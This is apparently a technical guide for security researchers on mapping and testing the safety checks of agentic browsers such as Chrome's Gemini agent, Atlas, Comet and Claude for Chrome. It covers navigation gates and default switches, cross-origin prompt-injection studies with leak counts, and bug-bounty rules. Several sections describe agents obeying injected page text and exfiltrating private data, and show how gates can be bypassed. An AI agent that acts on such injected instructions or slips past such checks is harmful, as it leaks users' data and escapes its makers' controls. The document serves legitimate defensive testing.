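| Log-only mode | The code records the server's refusal but lets the agent through | A refusal stops the agent | Off |
| Compare sites instead of origins | Approval for one host can cover related hosts | Each origin needs its own approval | Off |

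With the switch for comparing sites on, an agent that had approval for one origin could go to another on the same site without a new check. For example, shop.example.com and www.example.com are different origins in Chromium's terms but belong to the same site, so approval for one would cover the other. Sensitive sites are an exception because the code always compares them by origin.

The developers call the log-only mode a "dark launch". It lets them see how often a check would refuse before it disrupts anyone's tasks. A tester who saw the server return a refusal in this mode might reasonably think the gate had worked, even though the agent still went to the site. Oddly, the code does stop the navigation if it gets an error from the server instead of an answer.

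The most important default concerns new origins. Parker wrote that a critic checks a new origin for relevance before Chrome opens it, but in the public code from June 2026 the confirmation step is off by default. With the default settings, the gate lets an agent open an unfamiliar address unless a list blocks the address or the site is sensitive.

This doesn't show that Google dropped the check. Google can change settings like these through field trials, which turn features on or off for chosen groups of users without a new release. Google may also judge relevance on its server before it sends an action to the browser. The code offers some support for this, because certain actions arrive with an origin that the engine adds to its allowed set without requesting approval. The engine also has no step for the critic before an ordinary click, which suggests that the critic runs on the server.

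This explanation is harder to apply when a page navigates by itself. The planner didn't propose the move, so the server had no action to judge in advance. If the confirmation step really is off for users, the product would be most likely to differ from Parker's description in this case, so it is worth testing early.

Metrics can mislead as well. The engine sets one, "AppliedGate", to true when a destination is neither on an approved list nor familiar from the task. It does this before checking the switch for new origins, so with the default settings the metric is true for some navigations that go ahead.

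In *actor_util.cc*, Chromium (2025) runs the gate only if its feature is on and the browser was started without a command-line option that disables the agent's safety checks. Developers need such options, but a finding from a browser started with one wouldn't apply to ordinary users, so testers should keep a copy of the full launch command.

Defaults can change from one release to the next. In the Chromium source code published by Debian, a Linux distribution, *actor_features.cc* (2025) turns the allow list on by default in release 138 and off in release 139. If the list accepts only listed addresses, an agent that meets shop.example.com could be refused by the list in the older release and get a verdict from the blocklist service in the newer one, even with the same logic in *site_policy.cc*. Some log messages in *site_policy.cc* mention "dogfood" clients, meaning software that a company's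 own staff try out, so the list may have begun as a way to limit early trials.

### The check map

A check map puts this information in a table with one row per check. The column on who can influence the input is the most useful for planning attacks, because a check is only as reliable as the information it uses. An attacker can often choose the destination address, by putting a link on a page or misleading the planner, but can't edit Google's lists. The column on missing answers shows where a fault or outage could leave a gap in the checks.

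"Journal" in the table means the engine's internal record of actions and errors, which is separate from the work log that Chrome shows the user. "Metrics" are counts, which give less detail about a single run. "Not published" means that neither Parker nor the code described here gives the answer.

| Check | Trigger | Input | Who can influence the input | Kind of verdict | If no answer comes | Log |
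|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | The planner proposes an action | Metadata about the action | The planner, and a page through it | Model-based | Not published | Not published |
| Rule on model-generated addresses | The planner writes an address | The address | The planner, and a page through it | Deterministic | Not published | Not published |
| Company policy | A navigation | The destination address | The planner or a page picks the address; an administrator writes the policy | Deterministic | With no rule for the address, the next check runs | Metrics |
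| Static safety list | A navigation, or an action on an open page | The current and new addresses | The planner or a page picks the address; Google supplies the list | Deterministic | With no entry, the next check runs | Metrics for navigations; journal for blocked actions |
| Sensitive-site check | A navigation to another origin | The destination address | The planner or a page picks the address; Google supplies the list | Deterministic, by Parker's account | Treats the site as not sensitive if the check can't start | Metrics |
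| New-origin check | A navigation to an unfamiliar origin that isn't sensitive | The destination origin | The planner or a page | Off by default; otherwise the server's or the user's decision | Refuses on an error; no time limit in the file | Metrics, plus the journal for a user prompt |
| Prompt for a sensitive site | The sensitive-site check finds a match | The destination origin and the user's reply | The planner or a page picks the origin; the user replies | The user's decision | Refuses on an error; no time limit in the file | Journal records the request, metrics the reply |
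| Site policy | An action on an open page | The page's address and state | The planner or a page | Deterministic, with a blocklist service | Refuses, in revision 79f7967 | Journal, in the June code |
| Confirmation of payments and messages | A consequential action | Not published | Not published | Parker describes a mix of deterministic and model-based checks | Not published | Not published |

The rows also show that one attack can face several checks. If an injected review causes the planner to open an unfamiliar site, the critic, the rule on addresses and the navigation gate could each stop it. To learn which one did, a tester needs logs or a test with only one of those checks active. Checks may also share a weakness. The company policy, the safety list and the sensitive-site check all depend on someone having already listed the address, so all three could miss a newly registered domain.

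### Keeping the map current

Every row needs the revision it came from, which is the string of letters and digits that identifies one exact state of the code. The date someone saved a page is a poor substitute. The copy of *site_policy.cc* with the five steps was saved in November 2025, but it has 193 lines, the same as Chromium's *site_policy.cc* (2025) in Debian's release 138. In release 139, which someone had already saved in August, the file has 258 lines. The page saved in November therefore appears to hold older code than the one saved in August.

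The web address of a saved page can also mislead readers about how current the code is. Developers use the labels "main" and "HEAD" for the newest code, but a saved page keeps the code as it was on the day it was saved. The copy of the navigation throttle's header described above came from a "main" address in September 2025. A copy of Chromium's list of switches, saved from a "HEAD" address in October 2025, arranges them differently from the June 2026 version. The year in a file's copyright line doesn't show how current the code is either, because it records when someone created the file. The June 2026 engine still has 2025 at the top.

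Mirrors, which are copies of a project on other sites, can point testers to changes to look for. One on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, has a header dated January 15 in which Chromium (2025) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with named reasons, including an IP address, a wrong scheme and a lookalike domain (one that resembles a well-known site's name). A mirror isn't reliable proof, because its owner could have changed the file or stopped updating it, but the official code supports much of this one. The June 2026 engine uses named reasons, and Chromium (2025) includes a helper for lookalike domains in its site policy tests. The engine also uses a reason for the static safety list that is missing from the mirror's header, so the mirror was out of date by then.

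Chromium's folder for the agent had changed again by August 7, 2026. It still held the site policy, the throttle and the engine, but several files that the June engine relied on were gone, including those for the safety list and for remembering allowed origins. Their logic may have moved to a shared component called "origin_gating", which Chromium (2026) uses in another file from that month to limit the addresses that Chrome's developer tools can open. The component has places for a company policy, a user's confirmation and cases with no verdict, much like the steps in the June engine.

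In the developer tools' version, if the text that contains the rules is malformed, the code logs an error and then allows every address. That feature is separate from the agent, and nothing in the file shows that the agent's gate behaves the same way. The error handling is still a good reason to add a broken configuration to the cases in the map's column on missing answers, and to trace the agent's rows again through the new component before relying on the June version.

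## Mapping the checks in closed products by observation

Many agentic browsers have no public source code, and some have little documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed AI agents and their safety features, found no published safety evaluation or third-party test of Perplexity's Comet, and no description of how Perplexity contains the agent beyond its defences against prompt injection. Researchers have to work out the checks in a product like this from what the agent does.

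### Changing one condition at a time

The basic method is to run the same task twice with a single difference and see whether the result changes. For example, to test whether an agent treats frames from other origins differently, a tester builds a control page with no frame, a page with a frame from its own domain, and a page with a frame that has the same text but comes from another domain. The control page shows whether the agent can read the site at all.

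If the agent reports the text from the same-domain frame but not from the cross-domain one, something in the product depends on the origin. If it reports neither, it probably doesn't read frames at all, which also keeps the other site's text from the model but isn't an origin check. A tester who tried only the cross-domain page couldn't tell these two cases apart.

When Roesner and Kohlbrenner made this comparison on seven products, each product read both same-origin and cross-origin visible frames or neither. Origin mattered in two other tests. Comet read a second open tab from the same domain but not one from a different domain. Claude for Chrome read out-of-view text in a same-origin frame but only visible text in a cross-origin one. The researchers concluded that it processes cross-origin frames only as an image, perhaps a screenshot. The limit may therefore be a side effect of how the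 extension reads pages, so a tester shouldn't assume it is a deliberate check.

Researchers can easily change more than one condition by accident. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compares AI agents with ordinary crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically. Scripts checked the computer's graphics hardware on fewer than 0.5% of the agents' pages, but on 10% to 22% of the other crawlers' pages. The agents might have chosen different pages, so the study also crawled the same addresses without them. Scripts then checked the hardware at 16% to 17% of those addresses, so the choice of pages couldn't explain the gap. How each browser was launched was a likely cause, but the setups also differed in how they imitated human behaviour, and the study couldn't fully separate the two.

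Comparing Comet with Claude in Chrome has the same problem, because the model, the browser and the permissions all differ. Comparisons within one product are easier to interpret. Each version of the page also needs several runs.

### Finding out what refused

Suppose the tester asks the agent to open a page on domain B and the agent doesn't open it. The model may have declined, the browser may have blocked the address, a remote service may have advised against opening the page, or the site may have rejected the agent's request. The site's log and a few repeat runs can narrow down the cause.

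| Source of the refusal | What B's log shows | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Usually no request | The explanation varies between runs, and the result may depend on how the user words the request |
| The browser | No request, or one for a page that the agent never uses | The result stays the same for the same address and settings |
| A remote service | The same as for the browser | The result can change while the browser's version and settings stay the same |
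| The site | A request, followed by an error or a challenge page | The refusal disappears when the tester turns off the site's bot protection |

The tester should first open the page by hand in the same browser. If that fails too, the cause isn't specific to the agent. An empty log on B then rules out the site as the cause, unless the site uses an outside service that blocks visitors before they reach its server. A request in the log doesn't rule out the browser, because Chromium's navigation throttle, for example, can cancel a page after the server has responded.

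Testers can easily mistake a site's refusal for a check in the product. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven browsing agents against Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, and Cloudflare blocked only one. A tester who saw only that agent fail might think its maker had added a stricter check.

The server log may not show which requests came from the agent, because many agents run on Chromium and identify themselves to sites as an ordinary browser does. *FP-Agent* gave each visitor a separate copy of its site at an address containing ten random characters, and its server returned an error for any other address. A tester can likewise give each run its own address and attribute every request for that address to that run.

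On real sites, a tester can limit the comparison to pages that blocked neither the agent nor the ordinary crawler. *Beyond the Landing Page* did this to find out why its two agents encountered more tracking companies than ordinary crawls of the same addresses. On those pages, the agents still encountered 1.47 and 1.62 times as many, so blocking alone didn't explain the difference.

Refusals by the model and refusals by a remote service are the hardest to tell apart. The model usually runs on the maker's servers, so traffic to those servers just before a refusal fits both explanations. If the agent refuses however the user words the request, a service is more likely, but a well-trained model can be just as consistent. The tester may have to record the check as "model or remote service" in the check map.

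### Comparing what the agent says with what it did

Testers often ask the agent why it refused or what it can see. The answer may suggest what to test next, but the agent can be wrong about itself. Atlas told Roesner and Kohlbrenner that it could combine two tabs if the user visited and named each one. When they tried this, Atlas sometimes mixed in information from other pages they had visited.

Other answers had better support. Claude for Chrome could read a password that appeared on screen only as dots, and it said it had used a tool that reads the page's underlying structure. The result supports this, because a screenshot would have shown only the dots. Copilot in Microsoft Edge consistently said nothing in the page content suggested any frames. The researchers inferred that Copilot never receives frames, but they couldn't confirm it.

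Firefox's "Summarize page" button puts the whole prompt in the chat window, so the researchers could read it instead of inferring its contents. The prompt contained the tab's title and the text of the outer page, with no mention of a frame. The browser had left the frame out before the model received anything.

Summaries omit details by design, so a sentence missing from one is weak evidence that the agent never saw it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore asked follow-up questions, including about any frames on the page.

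A tester can record an agent's actions by putting a script on the test page. The script in *FP-Agent* recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movement. It showed that some agents pressed keys one at a time, while others pasted text or changed the field directly, and that some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. Such a script also lets a tester check an agent's claim that it typed nothing. It records only the page it runs on, so a frame within that page needs a separate script.

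### How the University of Washington team tested seven browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products by hand in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable version of each on a Mac. The products were Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Comet. They tested Atlas with and without its Agent Mode, which let it act on pages.

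The researchers built nine pages on two domains and asked three groups of questions. The largest group covered whether the agent reads content such as frames, other tabs, hidden text, text out of view and pages personalised for the user. The second covered what users type and what the agent can do, such as whether it reads a password field, enters text on instructions from the user or the page, or runs its own JavaScript. The third covered chats and whether information from one tab or conversation turns up in another.

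The researchers recorded a behavior as present if they saw the agent do it once. When an attempt failed, they repeated it at least three times in new chats before recording the behavior as absent. The table gives the results that matter most for attacks.

| Product | Reads frames | Reads a second tab | Reads a masked password | Types when the user asks | Follows the page's instructions | Uses past chats in other tabs |
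|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No | No |
| Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission | With permission | Yes |
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | If logged in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in auto browse | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
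| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | Same origin only | No | Yes, except passwords | No | Yes |

All seven products read the page as the signed-in user saw it, though Agent Mode did so only in its logged-in setting. All seven also read parts of the page that the user would have had to scroll to. Only Atlas and Claude for Chrome reported text that was hidden in the page's code. Only Claude for Chrome ran its own JavaScript, and it did so even inside frames from another origin.

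A product could be strict in one respect and permissive in another. Copilot ignored every frame but was the only agent that read tabs from other origins without asking. A tester who looked only at frames would have rated it among the safest.

### One working attack and three sets of preconditions

A complete attack worked only on Atlas in Agent Mode, which could read frames, type, and follow instructions it found on the page. The researchers put a simplified injection on a page with a frame from another domain and asked Atlas for a summary. Atlas included the frame's text in the summary and typed it into a form, which automatically submitted it to the attacker's server. The reverse attack, in which the frame took content from the surrounding page, also worked, and the researchers considered it more worrying.

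The attack worked only if the attacker controlled one of the two pages and the user asked for a summary. The model followed the injected text, and no other check stopped the transfer.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met only the preconditions. They read frames from other origins and could type into pages, but they refused the instructions on the test page. The researchers attributed those refusals to the models' guardrails and didn't try to develop better injections. According to a University of Washington summary, four of the seven browsers create ways to get around the same-origin policy. That is accurate about access, but the researchers carried out the theft on only one of the four. The makers' responses ranged from useful discussion to no reply.

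The team's advice to users shows why the preconditions matter. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn most strongly against Claude for Chrome, even though it refused the instructions that Atlas followed, because it can run its own JavaScript and so could do more damage than the others if an injection succeeded. In one demonstration, it read instructions in a frame and then changed the page around the frame, although the user had to agree first.

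Some risks don't require an injection. Near the end of the study, Comet listed seven animals that Alice, the invented person on the test pages, supposedly liked, and cited earlier chats and visited pages as its sources. If one of those pages had been malicious, a false statement on it could have ended up in the list.

### Limits of the Washington results

A "no" in the table is weaker evidence than a "yes". An agent that does something one time in five would fail four attempts in a row about 41% of the time. The researchers also say that they recorded what each agent does, and that it may be able to do more. Firefox clearly never sent the frame to the model, but most of the other refusals could have come from either the browser or the model. The difference matters because a better injection might change a model's answer but couldn't recover text that the browser never sent.

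A smaller weakness is that the test pages use the same facts on both domains. The framed pages give horses as the animal Alice likes, and the spare pages give koalas. The identical text makes the comparison between origins fair, but Comet's list of animals can't show which domain supplied which fact. Two invented names of the same length, one for each domain, would allow the same comparison and also show where a leak came from.

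The paper describes the software only as the latest stable versions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas release notes* list a new build on February 11, 2026, shortly after the tests, so a reader with an old copy of Atlas couldn't be sure it was the version tested.

### Trail of Bits' four trust zones

The Washington team started with the page and mapped what the agent can reach. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits instead divided the whole system into four trust zones and followed the data between them.

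- The chat context is the part of the agent in the user's browser, including the conversation so far.
- Third-party servers run the rest of the agent, usually including the model.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user deals with, each of which is a separate zone with its own private data.
- The external network is everything else, including attackers' sites and malicious documents.

Every tool the agent has, such as one that opens pages or reads files, moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the unwanted movements into four kinds.

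| Violation | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat | A planted document makes the agent give a false answer |
| CTX_IN | From the user's sites into the chat, and often on to the model's server | The agent reads private data on a site where the user is signed in |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the chat into the user's sites or browser | The agent signs the user in to an account that the attacker owns |
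| CTX_OUT | From the chat to the external network | The agent opens an address that contains data from the chat |

These violations do more harm in combination. An injection alone can plant a false belief. Adding CTX_OUT lets the attacker collect whatever is in the chat, and adding CTX_IN lets the attacker first fetch something worth collecting. In one test, a malicious page got an agent to load another site where the user was signed in and send out the user's name. The attacker only needed to control the page the user asked about. The browser used the existing login for the agent's request, and no check stopped the agent from sending out the name.

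The company's first recommendation is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser context without the user's cookies. A tester can use the Washington team's pigs-and-cows page to check whether a product does this. All seven products in the Washington study gave the personalised answer, so none of them had this isolation in the setting tested.

The examples from Trail of Bits show that these paths existed in some products. Trail of Bits doesn't name the products it attacked, because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure, and it gives no success rates.

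### One harmless task on both maps

Suppose a tester builds a small library site on domain A. It shows a signed-in user an invented surname and a list of borrowed books, next to a frame from domain B that advertises a reading group. The user asks the agent to summarise the page, then opens B's sign-up form in another tab and asks the agent to fill in the part about reading interests. The test contains no hidden instructions.

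| Step | The Washington team's question | Trail of Bits' label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the surname on A | Does it see the personalised page? | CTX_IN |
| The agent reads the advertisement in B's frame | Does it read frames from other origins? | A path for INJECTION, although this text is harmless |
| The user moves to B's tab | Does the chat carry over between tabs? | None, because the data stays in the chat |
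| The agent fills in B's form | Does it type when asked? | REV_CTX_IN if B is a site the user trusts, CTX_OUT if it is not |

The Washington questions are better than Trail of Bits' zones at locating a limit. They would show whether the agent ignores the advertisement because it comes from B, because it is in a frame or because it is out of view. The zones don't distinguish a page from the frames inside it, so a browser that hides only cross-origin frames would look the same on Trail of Bits' map as one that hides all frames.

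Trail of Bits' map shows that the surname may have left the user's computer at the first step, when the agent sent the page to the model's server. The Washington questions cover only what passes between sites and chats. They also test for actions mainly by asking the agent to type, so a browser with a "no" in that column might still leak data through a tool that opens an address or runs a search.

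The zones also account for attacks within a single site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent leaked contact names or parts of other messages. The message and the private data were both on Instagram, so a check that compares only page origins would have let the agent read them together. The library site would have the same problem if other readers could post reviews on it.

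A tester could still miss a leak with either map. Suppose the agent sees on A's page that the reader borrows crime novels, so it ticks "crime fiction" on B's form. B learns something from A's page, but the surname never appears in B's log, so a search for the canary data wouldn't find the leak. Trail of Bits' definition of CTX_OUT is broad enough to include the tick, and *AgentTell* (2026) deals with leaks like this, where the agent's behaviour reveals the information. To detect the leak, the tester would have to change the borrowed books, repeat the task and see whether the agent ticks a different box.

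### What has changed since the tests

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues, the Duke, Stanford and Berkeley team that studied the same-origin policy, published results for newer versions of Atlas and Comet. In each test, the agent handled private data on one page, then visited a page from another origin that contained an injection. The researchers paired ten kinds of private page with five kinds of destination and ran each pair three times by hand on imitation sites. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

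Their published counts for Atlas with GPT-5.5 add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs. Comet had refused the simple instructions in the Washington tests, but here it leaked in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two studies used different pages, injections and tasks, so Comet hasn't necessarily become less safe. But the result confirms the Washington team's warning that an agent that resists a simple injection may still follow a better one.

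Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs when the destination was an imitation Google Form, but in only 12 of 30 when it was an imitation GitHub page. The attacker owned the whole form but could only post text on GitHub. The two destinations also differ in that a form invites the agent to fill in data.

Wang and colleagues ran a control on BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other without an injection, no data crossed between them. In the passive test, where the user asks for a summary of a page that contains a private frame, data crossed in every run.

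OpenAI has withdrawn the Atlas browser, so nobody can repeat the Atlas tests on a supported version. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports that the company doesn't plan to recreate it exactly inside the ChatGPT app. Its features have moved to OpenAI's desktop app, Chrome extension and cloud browser, and researchers need to map the checks in each separately. The desktop app's built-in browser keeps its own logins and browsing state, according to 9to5Mac. Requests from the cloud browser will appear in a test site's log with a different IP address from the tester's.

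A tester can use the Washington team's published pages on all three. The frame and cookie pages are a good place to start, because they show whether the agent can reach another origin's content and whether it does so as the signed-in user. For the cookie test in the desktop app and the cloud browser, the tester has to set the cookie inside the browser that the agent controls. A cookie set in the tester's own Chrome won't exist there, so the agent would answer "cows" even if it uses every login it has.

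## Which checks count as security boundaries

A check map shows where something can stop an agent, but not which failures the maker will treat as vulnerabilities. A security boundary is a check that the maker has promised will keep an attacker from something, so the maker accepts its failure as a vulnerability. Other checks are defence in depth. They make an attack harder, but the maker never promised they would stop it, so a researcher who gets past one may have nothing to report yet.

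### A test for boundaries

Four questions help to sort the rows of a check map:

1. What has the maker promised that the check will do?
2. Which attacker does the promise cover?
3. What could a tester observe that would contradict it?
4. What would the user lose?

If any of these questions has no answer, the check is probably defence in depth. For instance, a maker's claim to take safety seriously gives a tester nothing to look for.

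Whether a check counts as a security boundary can depend on who the attacker is, which is easy to overlook. Companies can set policies that control what Chrome does on their employees' computers. According to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, as of August 2026, an employee who gets around such a policy generally hasn't found a security bug, except on ChromeOS. That answer doesn't cover a web page that steers the employee's agent to a site the company has blocked. The attacker is then an outsider, and the same policy might well be a boundary.

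### Applying it to five checks

A blocklist is the simplest case. Safe Browsing, Chrome's warning service, is mainly a list of known dangerous sites. Google promises to act on the list but not that it is complete, so Chromium's developers don't normally treat a missing malicious site as a security bug. They do treat it as one if a listed site loads anyway, for example by getting past the red warning page without any action from the user. Similarly, they describe Chrome's list of sensitive folders that websites may not open as defence in depth, so a folder missing from it isn't a security bug, especially as the user has to pick the folder before a site can read it.

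The same distinction works for other checks that combine a judgement with code that acts on it.

The model behind Chrome's navigation gate makes a bad judgement if it decides that a forum is relevant to buying a T-shirt, whereas the enforcement fails if the agent types into a forum that the gate never approved. Parker writes that the design "prevents a compromised agent from acting arbitrarily on unrelated origins", which answers the first two questions. A tester would look for a click or typed text on an unapproved origin, where the user could lose data or control of an account. The gate is therefore a boundary as designed, but confirmation of new origins was off by default in the public code from June 2026, so a tester has to establish that the gate was running before reporting that it failed.

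A confirmation prompt can be a boundary for one action and a weaker safeguard for another. Parker promises that the agent "will require" confirmation before it opens a listed bank, and this can be tested like Safe Browsing. Opening a listed bank with no prompt breaks the promise, while a bank missing from the list is a gap in coverage. In the June code, the agent proceeds without a prompt if the sensitive-site check can't start, so an attacker who could cause that fault could bypass the prompt.

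Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, which sounds like defence in depth rather than a security boundary. But Google's bug bounty covers attacks that make the agent act without confirmation, so a missing prompt can count as a vulnerability if an attacker caused the purchase. If the user requested the purchase and the agent didn't ask for confirmation, the failure is an ordinary bug because no attacker was involved.

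A prompt can also appear but fail to protect the user. Chromium's developers judge misleading screens by what a "reasonable and prudent" user would do, meaning someone who isn't a security expert but pays attention to the browser's warnings. A prompt that named the wrong site could deceive such a person, but approving an accurate prompt without reading it wouldn't count as being deceived. The developers also want reports of prompts that people can accept by accident, such as by holding down Enter.

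Google describes Chrome's classifier for prompt injection as defence in depth. Parker concedes that it "cannot flag everything", so a page that it misses isn't a vulnerability in itself. Chrome's developers also treated the XSS Auditor, a filter that tried to catch cross-site scripting, as a second line of defence. They didn't accept bypasses as security bugs, and they removed the filter in Chrome 78. Parker also promises, however, that the browser will prevent actions based on content that the classifier has flagged. If the agent followed instructions in a review that the classifier had flagged, this enforcement would have failed. An outside tester may be unable to see such a failure, since Google hasn't published whether the classifier's verdicts appear in a log.

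A model's refusal is the weakest of the five. According to Chromium, the guardrails that keep the output of Chrome's AI features safe and reasonable don't form a security boundary. In The Hacker News' *Google adds layered defenses to Chrome* (2025), David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre, says more generally that language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt", and recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. A tester who gets a model to follow text on a page has therefore not crossed a boundary yet, though the same text may be the first step of an attack that does.

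### What Chrome pays for and what it turns away

When Google published the design of its agent in December 2025, it offered up to $20,000 for demonstrated breaches of the agent's security boundaries. The Hacker News lists three kinds of indirect prompt injection that qualify:

- The attacker makes the agent carry out a rogue action without confirmation.
- The attacker gets sensitive data out without an effective opportunity for the user to approve it.
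- The attacker bypasses a mitigation that should ideally have prevented the attack.

Because of the word "effective" in the second, a researcher can argue that the user had no effective opportunity to refuse if a prompt appears only after the data has left or asks the user to continue without naming the recipient.

The third is harder to interpret. It might cover an injection that gets past the User Alignment Critic, even if a later confirmation prompt stops the purchase. But Google offered rewards for serious vulnerabilities, and under the FAQ a report generally has to show harm to the user. A researcher who gets past one layer without causing harm should check the exact wording of the current rules before counting on a reward.

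Google also changed its payments in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) reports a flat $2,000 for medium-severity flaws that don't involve memory errors, if the report includes a fix or leads directly to one. High-impact escapes from Chrome's sandbox that don't involve memory errors can earn up to $20,000. The new scale also applies to undecided reports submitted after April 30, 2026.

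The AI section of the FAQ is more useful for deciding what to report. The table condenses the answers that Chromium's developers give there.

| What the researcher can show | The developers' answer |
|---|---|
| A prompt typed by the user produces inappropriate output | Not a security issue; use the feedback button |
| A prompt typed by the user reveals the system prompt or reaches Google's servers | Not a Chrome bug, but possibly one for another Google bounty |
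| An attacker persuades the user to paste in a malicious prompt | Not a breach of a boundary |
| Text on a page, or in its address, changes the AI's output | Expected, unless it leads to further harm |
| Invisible text changes the output | Expected; failing to remove it isn't a vulnerability |
| The output contains a link that would leak information if the user followed it | Not a new way to attack, since pages can already supply links |
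| Page content makes the AI take unintended actions or leak information | Possibly a security issue; report it |
| Page content runs a script inside the AI feature | Report it, unless the tester injected the script with developer tools |

If Gemini's answer contains a link whose address includes the user's customer number, the developers don't count that as a vulnerability, because the user still has to click. If the agent opens the link itself, page content has caused a leak, and the finding belongs in the row on leaks. A tester who finds such a link therefore still needs to check whether the agent will open it.

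Atlas and Claude for Chrome both read hidden text in the Washington tests, which helps an attacker hide instructions from the user. In Chrome, reading hidden text still wouldn't count as a vulnerability unless it led to a harmful result.

The developers ask that a report of harmful actions include every file used in the demonstration and a recording that begins with a fresh session. The Gemini session and the model's version are also helpful.

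### Rating a cross-origin leak

Once the developers accept a bug as a vulnerability, they rate it. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* has four levels:

- Critical bugs let an attacker read or change anything on the computer that the user can. The aim is to get a fix to all users in under 30 days.
- High-severity bugs let an attacker impersonate another origin or read its data. The aim is 60 days.
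- Medium-severity bugs expose limited information, or do harm only in combination with other bugs.
- Low-severity bugs would normally rank higher but have extreme mitigating factors or a very limited scope. Fixes for them don't normally go into the current stable release.

Suppose a test in Chrome shows a violation of the invariant from the section on scope, that a customer number on domain A never reaches the server behind a frame from domain B. The guidelines have no example that involves an AI agent, so the ratings below are estimates from the closest cases.

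| What the attack requires | Likely rating | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for an ordinary summary | High | Disclosing one site's data to another is an example of High |
| Site A must also meet several unusual conditions | Medium | So is a bypass of the same-origin policy that works only on such pages |
| The user must make an unusual request | Medium | Unusual interaction normally lowers the rating by one level |
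| Both of the above | Low | Each mitigating factor can lower the rating |
| The user must do something nobody would realistically do | Not a security bug | The developers treat it as a functional bug |

The first rating applies because the result is the same as if B had broken the same-origin policy directly. Parker supports this comparison, calling an unrestricted, compromised agent "effectively a Site Isolation bypass".

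The rating will often depend on whether the request is unusual. Asking for a summary is typical use, unlike telling the agent to do whatever the page says, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner did in their simplest injection test. If the same attack also works with a summary request, the tester should report that version.

Chromium's developers don't lower a bug's severity rating because it affects only a particular group of users, so a leak in auto browse shouldn't rank lower just because only paying subscribers have the feature. A bug in a feature that is off by default for everyone also keeps its rating, but it is exempt from the usual deadlines. Letting web content read arbitrary local files is an example of a Critical bug, the level above High, so an agent that uploaded any file a page requested could be rated Critical.

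The guidelines have no rule for rating an attack that works only some of the time, which is normal when a model is involved. The closest precedent is in the March 2025 bounty rules, where Google classed a bug as mildly mitigated, and paid less for it, if the attacker had to win a race condition (which depends on lucky timing). By analogy, a leak that succeeds in one run out of five might earn less than a reliable one. A good argument against a large reduction is that an attacker can put the same advertisement in front of a million people and still succeed against many of those whose agents read it.

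### Criteria outside the Chrome programme

Google runs a separate bounty for its AI products. According to SecurityWeek, it pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either, and up to $10,000 in a lower tier. Because these amounts depend on what happened to the victim and in which product, a researcher can classify an attack without identifying which check failed, whereas Chrome's third category is about the check.

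Anthropic's permissions guide for Claude in Chrome bans purchases, which is a stronger promise than Google's "will try to pause". The ban has no exceptions, so a single order in a test shop would break it, even if the user asked for the order and no attacker was involved. But the guide is written for users and isn't a bounty policy, so a researcher would still have to ask Anthropic whether it treats a broken rule as a vulnerability or as the model misbehaving.

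### Is a precondition finding enough?

A precondition finding shows that an attack would work if one more step, usually the injection, succeeded. The Washington team's results for Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet were precondition findings, because apparently only the models' refusals prevented a theft. It is debatable whether a maker should treat such a finding as a vulnerability.

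The case for the researchers starts from the makers' own position that a model's refusal isn't a security boundary. If that's true, a product that relies only on the refusal has no boundary between the two sites. A maker can't reasonably tell one researcher that refusals guarantee nothing and another that a refusal makes the product secure.

Browser makers already accept findings that assume an earlier step of the attack has succeeded. Chrome runs a web page's code in a renderer, a process that the sandbox keeps away from the rest of the computer. Chromium's developers rate a sandbox escape as High severity even if the attacker must take over the renderer first. Google's March 2025 rules went further for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which has a smaller sandbox of its own. Researchers started with a testing tool that gave them control inside this sandbox, and could earn up to $20,000 just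 for showing that they could get out. Google offered the money even though it didn't yet consider the V8 sandbox a full boundary. An equivalent test of an agent would replace the planner's proposals with hostile ones and see which ones the rest of the product stopped.

Later evidence, including Comet's leaks in the tests by Wang and colleagues, also favours the researchers. The security company Zenity has demonstrated attacks on Claude in Chrome and Atlas that led to account takeovers and unauthorised Amazon purchases. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* attributes the weakness in Atlas to its architecture rather than a traditional software bug. Trail of Bits identifies inadequate isolation as the root cause of its attacks, and *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, traces new security problems to agents having to work across site boundaries.

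The makers can argue that the user wanted the agent to have access to several sites. An agent that couldn't read a recipe on one site and fill a cart on another would be safer but much less useful, so access isn't a defect until someone shows harm. A tester outside the company also can't see every check. In Chrome, the critic may run on Google's server, so a researcher who says that only the model's refusal is left to stop an attack could be mistaken. Trying the full attack is the surest way to find out whether another check would stop it.

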